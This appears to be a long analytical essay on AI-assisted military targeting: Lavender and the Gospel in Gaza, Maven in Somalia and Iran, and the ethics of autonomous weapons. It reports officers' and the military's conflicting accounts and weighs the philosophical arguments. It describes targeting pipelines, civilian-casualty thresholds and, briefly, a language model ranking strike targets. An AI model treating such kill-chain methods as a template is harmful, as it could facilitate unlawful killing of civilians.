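The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the Gospel's algorithms search satellite images, intercepted messages and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day. Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on press reports, adds that the Gospel also listed the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which were civilian buildings that the military attacked to shock people into pressuring Hamas.

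### Lavender as officers described it

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender's use comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham anonymously how strikes on junior militants worked in the war's first weeks.

1. Engineers gave Lavender data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features they shared, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones.
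2. It gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers chose the score above which someone became a potential target. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. This took about 20 seconds.
5. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the man entered his family's home.
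6. Another program estimated how many civilians were in the building. Officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.
7. The air force bombed the house, usually at night and with unguided bombs.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people on the list and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the sources said, officers no longer had to look at the evidence behind a name. This goes beyond automation bias, in which people do not check a machine's output enough, because the officers had been told they did not need to check.

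The sources disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said it was a few weeks before everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking software. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) has published a long reply, last updated in October 2026. The IDF says it is completely false that the tools select targets by themselves or that the military uses them to strike in breach of international law. It describes the process as follows:

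1. Lavender, a "general-purpose database", organises and cross-references intelligence that the military already holds. The Gospel suggests objects that may have a link to an armed group.
2. A trained analyst independently examines the basis for a suggestion and any other relevant sources, and determines whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. Neither tool may be the sole basis for this.
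3. An authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target.
4. Officers from other professions assess it, taking legal and humanitarian considerations into account.
5. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, decides whether to strike. The rules require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike, and forbid approving strikes by category.

In its earlier statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denies having any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It says that most of the munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers work out where to release the others. It also denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and accuses Hamas of hiding fighters and weapons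 in homes, hospitals and schools. The military told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture reported by Human Rights Watch. In it, the head of data science at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected links to armed groups. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology.

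The rest of the military's account and much of what the officers said could both be true, because the military mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what people did. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that checks varied between units. Some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the listing alone.

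Two people told The Washington Post that the military had at first required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the paper that some poorly trained troops attacked without confirming the predictions. The anonymous sources of the three reports may overlap, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the systems. Still, the claim that some units checked very little is now fairly well supported, though how common this was remains unknown.

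### Who made which decision

Anyone who says that "the machine chose" or "a human decided" is lumping together at least four decisions.

| Decision | Officers' accounts | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a target | The high command made every militant a target, whatever his rank. Lavender's scores picked out individuals. | An analyst identifies each target and an intelligence officer approves it. |
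| What score is enough | Intelligence officers set the threshold and lowered it when targets ran short. | No system predicts who is a terrorist, and an entry in the database is never enough. |
| How many civilian deaths to accept | The high command set a general limit, and senior generals or politicians approved the highest tolls. Software estimated how many people were inside. | Commanders assess the expected harm of each strike individually. |
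| Whether to strike now | Software signalled that the target was at home. Mid-ranking officers could authorise the strike. | An operational commander decides. |

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership issued an order that widened the list of targets and allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military has acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after the attack that day. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes risked up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more.

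The rank of the officers who set Lavender's threshold is not public. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said senior commanders did not make such decisions.

The right cutoff score depends on how bad it would be to kill a civilian compared with leaving a militant alive, which phone data cannot determine. The threshold for withdrawing life support likewise depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

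### The 10% error rate

If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no affiliation with Hamas. Lavender would then have wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600, in a population of 2.3 million. As with Patriot and friendly aircraft, even a small error rate produces many mistakes across a very large group.

If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could plausibly put the true number of mistakes anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Moving the threshold could have a larger effect. Suppose the staff took their sample from a list of 25,000 names, of which 10% were wrong. Officers then lowered the threshold and added 12,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 30% were wrong. The longer list would contain 2,500 + 3,600 = 6,100 mistakes, or about 16% of its 37,000 names.

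The figure also depends on what the staff counted as an affiliation. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of Hamas operatives included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he regarded as civilians. Another source said that when officers lowered the threshold, the software began to mark police and civil defence workers. A checker who used the same loose definition would have recorded some of these people as correctly identified.

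The sample counted a listed person as an error only if he lacked the affiliation. It did not measure whether the phone still belonged to the man on the list. One senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The sample also did not measure whether the man was at home when the bomb fell. +972 Magazine quotes a source who knew of a case in which the target was at home at 8 p.m. but had left before the building was bombed at 3 a.m. with two other families inside. Most importantly, the 10% did not include civilians who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

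### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Three duties in international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, bear on these strikes. They apply whatever tools an army uses.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct strikes only at military objectives, including members of organised armed groups and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian. It sets no required percentage of certainty, but a score based partly on changing phones or addresses is weak evidence in a war zone, where many people have to do both.

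Human Rights Watch also objects to positive-unlabelled learning, the method by which the software was probably trained. Engineers supply examples of suspected militants and data on a large population whose status nobody has confirmed, so the program has no reliable set of civilians for comparison.

The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, for example by warning them or choosing a smaller bomb. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, but a 20-second check of the target's sex is hard to defend when more evidence is available and the target is asleep at home.

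This duty also includes estimating how many civilians are present. According to Kingsley, officers often took the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share who seemed to have left the neighbourhood, judging by phone signals. In November 2023, the military hit a house in Gaza City and said it had been trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, so this method could not have produced an estimate above 16. But relatives had moved in, and 52 people were inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

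Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Even if software could predict with certainty that a strike would kill one militant and 12 civilians, an officer would still have to judge how much the militant's death would help, which depends on whether he guards a gate or commands a rocket unit. The officer would then have to decide whether that advantage is worth 12 lives. Military advantage and civilian deaths have no common unit, and no later event can show that the decision was right in the way that an autopsy can confirm a diagnosis.

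Armies applying the same legal standard have therefore set very different limits on civilian deaths. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, said that the limit was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden.

A general limit can be lawful if it is only a ceiling and a commander still weighs each strike beneath it. The military says its commanders did this. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described the limit as a standing permission and said that nobody weighed the individual strikes. If they are right, nobody made the judgement that proportionality requires, even though a person approved every strike. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) goes further and argues that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law.

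### Policy and machine

The officers' figures suggest that the rules put far more civilians at risk than Lavender's mistakes did. The table shows the most deaths the rules would have permitted in 100 strikes on supposed junior militants. The second row leaves out the ten mistaken strikes, which a perfect machine would have avoided.

| Invented case | Men wrongly marked | Other civilian deaths permitted | Total |
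|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors, limit of 15 | 10 | 1,500 | 1,510 |
| No errors, limit of 15 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 10% errors, limit of 5 | 10 | 500 | 510 |

Perfect identification would lower the permitted toll by 11%, and a limit of five would lower it by 66%. The permitted toll is a maximum, not an estimate of how many people died. The military leadership could have changed the limit in an afternoon without modifying the software.

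The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, supports the same conclusion. In 2014, Kingsley reports, the military telephoned his neighbours twice and dropped a small warning projectile before bombing his home, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, it bombed the house he was visiting without warning and killed him and 20 of his relatives. The main change was in the military's rules for strikes. Al-Najjar had been a known target for at least nine years, so the military did not need Lavender to find him, and the bomb was precision-guided.

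But the software mattered. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The army could do little with an order to attack all of them until it had a way to produce their names. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The military rejects this accusation about the campaign's purpose, but the point about the software's speed does not depend on it.

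Careful checks would have slowed the campaign without making it impossible. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. Vetting all 37,000 names for five hours each would have taken 185,000 hours, or about seven weeks for 300 analysts working 12 hours a day on nothing else. The officers say their superiors were shouting for more targets.

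One of them defended the software with a version of the error argument, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, but people in that state of mind also set the threshold and the number of civilian deaths allowed. Using a machine to apply those choices without emotion does not correct them.

### Evidence from Somalia and Iran

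*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in early American use of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, in Somalia. Supporters of AI-assisted targeting often expect it to spare civilians, but civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction. This does not show that the software caused the increase, because commanders may have attacked more often or under looser rules over the same period.

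The United States has since used a much more capable targeting system against Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to recommend targets and weapons. Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into the system, ranks targets and drafts legal justifications. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. On that day, 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials.

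The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval compound. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. It is unclear whether anyone made an optional check of the underlying intelligence before the strike.

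Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who had compiled and reviewed the target list. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials familiar with it also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. None of this reporting establishes that AI picked out the school or that anyone let software decide to attack it.

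Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may be true, but it does not show how well people check what they approve. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This added automation could have helped in Minab, where the school had its own website.

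## Whether an accurate machine may choose whom to kill

In Gaza and Iran, people approved the attacks that software helped to plan. An autonomous weapon needs no such approval once someone has activated it. Critics often object that it would kill the wrong people, but engineers may one day build a weapon that kills fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do in the same kind of fighting. Preventing unlawful deaths would then be a reason to use the weapon, and anyone who still wanted a person to choose each target would need a reason that does not depend on the machine's mistakes.

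### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known argument for such weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. A robot need not defend itself, so it can wait until it has clearly identified a target, even if the enemy destroys it first. It feels no fear or anger. It can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can, and it need not repeat the mistake of the Vincennes crew, who perceived the attack they expected. Arkin adds that robots serving beside soldiers could report war crimes, and that their presence might prevent some.

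The point about self-defence is convincing, but it only supports taking people off the battlefield. A person who controls an armed robot from a safe distance has no need to shoot first either, so the point does not justify letting the robot decide whom to kill. Better reasons for autonomy are that remote operators can still be careless or callous, and that they need a radio link that an enemy can jam.

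Much of the case rests on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, it sampled 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and was the first survey in its series to cover battlefield ethics. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat people.

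An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops had not acted on such thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had. But the survey is weak evidence on whether a weapon would kill unlawfully less often than troops do, because it covered kicks and broken property, not unlawful killings.

Soldiers can also improve. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied an American brigade in Iraq whose officers led 60 to 90 minutes of training, using discussions of clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The team anonymously surveyed about 400 soldiers before the training and about 400 some three months afterwards. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a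 comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the intensity of combat was the best predictor of misconduct, so quieter months could explain some of the improvement. Even so, Arkin looks too pessimistic when he says that expecting ordinary people to obey the laws of war is unrealistic, even after training.

In *Robots and respect*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) doubts that soldiers' actual conduct is the right standard. He points out that a soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Civilians can demand that he kill none. This is a good answer to the soldier, but a government that has to send either soldiers or machines knows that both will make mistakes, and it would need a strong reason to send whichever makes more. Sparrow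 accepts that fewer civilian deaths would be a strong argument for the weapon if results were all that mattered.

The results would also depend on how often armies used such weapons. If a robot halves the number of unlawful killings per attack but its owners attack three times as often, unlawful killings rise by half. Governments may go to war more readily when they risk none of their own soldiers, and even some of the weapons' defenders take this concern seriously. But the concern applies to remote weapons in general, and having a person choose each target would do little to remove it.

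### The ethical governor

To keep a robot within the law, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the robot's control program and its weapons. It is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. His laboratory built a prototype and tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor works as follows.

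1. It checks whether the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
2. It turns the situation into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. A single match blocks the attack.
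4. It checks whether any order requires the attack. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings.
6. It compares the expected harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, and permits the attack only if the harm is within the limit.

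The limits come from a table that the team filled with invented values.

| Importance of the target | Greatest civilian harm permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Somebody therefore has to weigh lives against military advantage in advance, and the governor only looks up the result. That person also has to say how many deaths count as "low". In one simulation, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi nearby. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

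In another simulation, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery, which the prohibitions treated as cultural property. If they had been burying their comrade in an open field, that rule would not have applied. A person who held fire would probably do so because the men were mourning, which matters just as much in a field.

The prototype's designers also assumed that the robot could tell who was a lawful target. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, shows what this requires when the target wears no uniform. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to support one side against the other. A man firing a rifle from his window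 may be attacking the soldiers in the street or defending his family from looters. The governor would have to determine which he was doing, and a more accurate image of the rifle would not be enough for that.

Sparrow thought in 2016 that only a machine with human-level general intelligence could make judgements like these. He also rejected the idea that the robot could refer hard cases to a person, arguing that a machine that cannot judge a case reliably cannot be trusted to notice that the case is hard. This argument goes too far, because recognising a difficulty is often easier than resolving it. A junior doctor may know when to call a consultant without knowing what the consultant will do. Language models have also become far better at reasoning about context, as their results in diagnosis show, although an unfamiliar street under fire would be a much harder test.

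The governor has had little visible influence on weapons. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use it, and Arkin told Robohub that his group had developed a version for health care.

### How well soldiers judge

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) examines a Human Rights Watch example in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch expects a soldier to understand the scene and a machine to mistake the children and their mother for two armed people and a third person charging.

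Heller replies that the case depends mostly on recognising objects and words. If the guns are visibly toys, good image software should identify them. If the mother shouts "stop playing" in a language the soldier does not speak, the machine has the advantage. He concedes that a person would do better if the guns looked real and the mother's words were unclear, because the person could recognise fear and play. But the soldier would have to read the mother's face correctly, see that the children were playing, conclude that they were harmless and lower his weapon in time. Heller asks how likely that is for a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours.

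This fairly corrects an idealised picture of soldiers, but it doesn't show that machines already do better. Two of the systems Heller cites recognised clothing and certain types of gun about 95% of the time, and neither figure comes from a battlefield. He also agrees that software will struggle to assess an attack's military value, but expects soldiers to struggle just as much.

The objections so far concern what machines can do, and engineers may eventually overcome them. The remaining objections are easier to test if we assume that engineers have succeeded and that a weapon attacks only people whom the law allows an army to kill.

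### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court could fairly try when the aircraft made the decision.

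Sparrow argues that no one can justly be held responsible for the machine's choice. The programmers built a system meant to make its own choices, and they may have warned the army that it could choose badly. The commander could neither predict nor control this choice. Putting the machine on trial makes little sense if nobody can punish it. Sparrow also holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for each death in it, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin and the families of the dead never learn who killed their relatives or why. He therefore concludes that armies may not use such weapons.

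The weak point is the claim about the commander, who may be able to predict how often the weapon will attack unlawfully without predicting whom it will attack. Suppose tests show that it attacks unlawfully in 2% of missions. A commander who orders 100 missions should expect about two such attacks, and the chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). That commander has knowingly accepted the risk, and it is fair to ask both the commander and the officials who bought the weapon to justify it. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a patient dies despite a surgeon's care. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war, but he does not accept a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

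Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible for what. That could work if armies assigned responsibility before using the weapon. Otherwise, blame may fall on whoever was nearest, as with the Patriot officer in 2003. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the responsibility gap altogether, arguing that it relies on an incoherent idea of a machine that truly decides but is not responsible for its decisions.

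A perfectly accurate weapon would never bomb the surrendering soldiers, so no one would have a crime to answer for. The families of soldiers it killed lawfully could still ask who was responsible, but the commander could answer them, since the weapon did what the commander had sent it to do. The responsibility gap is therefore a weak objection to perfect weapons, though a serious one to unreliable weapons. By 2016, Sparrow himself had moved some way from the argument, suspecting that it depends on a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have.

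### Dignity and respect

Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sparrow and others, distinguishes whether a machine could apply the laws of war from whether it ought to. He compares killing in war with a trial. A court has to consider the evidence and competing interpretations and reach a reasoned view, and he would not accept a program in place of the judge however well it performed. He argues that nobody may override a person's right to life without similar consideration by a human being.

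The comparison with a criminal trial fits some killings better than others. The laws of war let a soldier shoot an enemy in uniform who is asleep far behind the front, without asking what that man has done or thinks. A court would not convict anyone without considering both. A suspected militant in civilian clothes is more like a defendant, because the attacker has to establish facts about him in particular. Even then, Asaro thinks human approval is sufficient only if the person giving it has time, training and enough information, and is accountable for the result, which rules out a 20-second check.

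Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs the victim. In a passage that Heller quotes, he wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision, even if it is more accurate than people. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) sets out more of his reasoning. He argued that the target becomes an object to destroy and has no chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity. The people in whose name the army kills also lose something, he argued, because they no longer make the moral decision themselves.

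This objection does not depend on mistakes, so it applies even to a perfectly accurate machine. The usual reply is that it would also condemn ordinary acts of war. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued that such acts may have every feature that seems to offend dignity in autonomous weapons. Heller gives the examples of a bomber crew at 25,000 feet and soldiers who fire into an area to stop anyone from crossing it, neither of whom see their victims as individuals. The person below usually can't tell whether a human or a program released the bomb. Some victims might even prefer a machine, because it does not hate them, or because pleading with someone who could show mercy but refuses causes a special anguish.

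Sharkey sees many good reasons to ban autonomous weapons but concludes that they are not unique in offending dignity, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. However, someone who accepts the argument from dignity could consistently apply it to older weapons too, and condemn some bombing. People have long felt uneasy about anonymous killing from a distance, and most states have renounced anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them.

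Sparrow offers a more careful version, based on an essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

1. Even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons.
2. To do so, an attacker must direct the attack at the enemy as a person, for a reason that concerns him, such as that he is fighting.
3. This requires a relationship between two people, the attacker and the target.
4. If the machine does the killing, there is no such relationship.

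The last step assumes that the machine is the killer. Sparrow acknowledges that one could equally call it the means by which a commander kills, like a cruise missile fired at a building whose occupants the missile officer cannot name. Heller insists on this second view, arguing that an autonomous weapon decides nothing because people have determined which kinds of person and object it will attack.

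The claim that a human chooses the targets by launching the weapon is more convincing for some missions than for others. A torpedo that seeks any submarine within range, an example Heller uses, has little need to distinguish between targets, because a submarine in a battle is almost always a warship. The claim is weaker for a weapon that circles over a town for a month, looking for men with rifles. In many places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and the commander who launched the weapon had no reason for killing that applies to every man it might find. The longer the weapon operates, the wider its area and the more varied the people there, the less a decision at launch can count as a decision about any of them. Supporters also cannot easily praise a weapon for making complex choices without people and then call it a mere tool.

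Sparrow also argues that sending a robot to kill someone can be disrespectful even if the commander is the one who kills. What counts as respect depends partly on shared custom. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet armies treat it as a crime because of the contempt it expresses. Likewise, if most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, then sending one is disrespectful. Sparrow admits that this argument is weaker than critics of the weapons might like, because customs change. If people grew used to such weapons, using them would no longer be disrespectful, even though the weapons themselves had not changed.

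### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two further objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes do wrong where a thoughtful person would not. They also argue that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

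The funeral in the cemetery shows how a rule can leave out what matters. A machine might still do better, because a program trained on examples can distinguish cases that nobody has managed to define. Tests would have to establish whether it judges strange new cases as a wise person would, and the testers would first need to agree on the right answers. Perfect accuracy under the law would not remove this objection, because the law permits some killings that are wrong. By definition, the objection would not apply to a machine that was also morally perfect.

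The objection about reasons would remain even then. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser ask readers to imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain group, joins the army when his country has a just cause to fight them, and kills only lawful targets. Most people would think something was wrong with sending him, although he breaks no rule. The problem is that he kills for bad reasons, and a similar objection applies to a machine because, on this view, it has no reasons at all.

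The comparison is inexact because part of what disturbs people about the racist is his hatred and the risk that he will act on it when no one is watching, and a machine has no hatred. If the weapon is the commander's tool, the reasons that matter are the commander's, and these may be good. In a passage that Heller cites, Purves and his colleagues accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection. That seems right, and it suggests that acting for the right reasons matters most when the two forces would cause similar numbers of deaths.

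### The power to hold fire

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus objects even to a robot that complies perfectly with the laws of war. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, out of pity or because killing seems pointless, while a robot will fire whenever its conditions for firing are met. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he chose not to shoot an enemy who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature.

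Restraint of this kind does not appear in a count of unlawful killings. Suppose soldiers and machines each meet 1,000 people they may lawfully kill and 1,000 they may not.

| Invented case | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets killed | 950 | 1,000 |
| Unlawful targets killed | 20 | 2 |
| Total killed | 970 | 1,002 |

The machines commit 90% fewer unlawful killings but kill 32 more people. By Arkin's standard they are much better. Whether they are better overall depends on what happens to the 50 people the soldiers spared, some of whom may go on to kill others. Engineers could lower the total by having the machines spare one lawful target in 20 at random, but this would match only the number of people the soldiers spared, not their reasons for sparing them, such as a man being half-dressed.

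Arkin cites a claim that only 15% of American infantrymen in one wartime study had fired at the enemy, and treats it as a sign of how hard it is to make people fight. Historians have since questioned the figure. But if it is even partly right, soldiers' reluctance to fire has spared many lives, and armies that replace soldiers with machines would lose that reluctance.

Heller answers that the law does not require compassion, that anger and stress in combat do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion can itself have bad results. An army could also program its robots to be stricter than the law, for example to attack only people who are about to shoot. This would be less dangerous than asking the same of soldiers, because a robot has nobody inside it. Such a policy of restraint might save more lives than occasional acts of mercy.

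Policies can change, though, and a soldier's power to refuse also limits what leaders can order. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the troops if they kept killing. Most of the soldiers at My Lai did not refuse, and Arkin's governor, with its rules intact, would have blocked the massacre. But two authorised people acting together could change the governor's permanent rules, so a government that wanted a massacre would need to persuade only those two people rather than a company of soldiers. Perfect accuracy would not remove this worry, because accuracy only means that a weapon attacks the people its rules identify.

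### A girl scouting for the Taliban

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a case in his book *Army of None* (2018) that tests several of these arguments. His sniper team was hiding on a ridge in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six brought two goats up from a village. She walked slowly around the team, glancing at them, and left. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The soldiers had heard chirping and taken it for whistling to the goats, but later realised it came from a radio.

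The team got away and afterwards discussed what to do if something similar happened again. They considered options such as detaining the person and searching for a radio, but nobody suggested shooting a child. Scharre believes the law would have allowed it, because the law defines combatants by what they do and sets no minimum age.

The Red Cross guidance supports him, at least if the soldiers had known about the radio. Reporting their position was likely to cause them serious harm, led directly to an attack, and helped one side against the other. Heller notes that the guidance gives identifying targets for fighters as an example, and that even young children can lose their protection this way. While the soldiers were unsure what she was doing, they had to presume she was a civilian. Some lawyers would add that they were not allowed to kill her if they could safely capture her, but others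 reject this reading. Scharre concludes that shooting her would have been wrong even if it was legal, and he doubts that a robot would distinguish between what is legal and what is right.

A robot's actions would depend on its orders. The ethical governor holds fire unless an order requires an attack, so mere permission to shoot enemy scouts would not have endangered the girl. An order to attack anyone who reported the team's position would have endangered her, unless someone had added an exception for children. Anyone who thought of that exception could easily write it, but the next scout may be a boy of 14, or a confused old man whom the Taliban have forced to carry a radio, and each would need his own exception. Scharre's team could judge the girl's case without having foreseen it.

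The case is less favourable to human judgement than it first appears. Scharre's soldiers behaved well, but not every team rules out such a killing so quickly. Marcus Luttrell, a US Navy SEAL, wrote that his team in Afghanistan in 2005 debated whether to kill three goatherds, one of them a boy, who had discovered them. The team let them go, and three of its four members died in the attack that followed. The men considered killing the goatherds because they feared for their own lives. A robot would have had much less reason to consider it, which is Arkin's point about self-defence.

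### Public aversion to moral decisions by machines

If respect depends partly on custom, as Sparrow argues, then people's reactions to these weapons are part of the moral case. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reports nine studies of such reactions. Participants read about moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and preferred a human to make them, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. The aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well.

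Bigman and Gray tried to reduce this aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more able to feel, and describing it as more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. The participants were reacting to short descriptions, and people may react differently to machines they have used for years, as their acceptance of defibrillators suggests.

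Later experiments have more often varied the question than repeated it. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz asked people about a missile strike on terrorists that would endanger a child. More than 80% of those willing to judge the machines thought the strike should go ahead, whether a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command.

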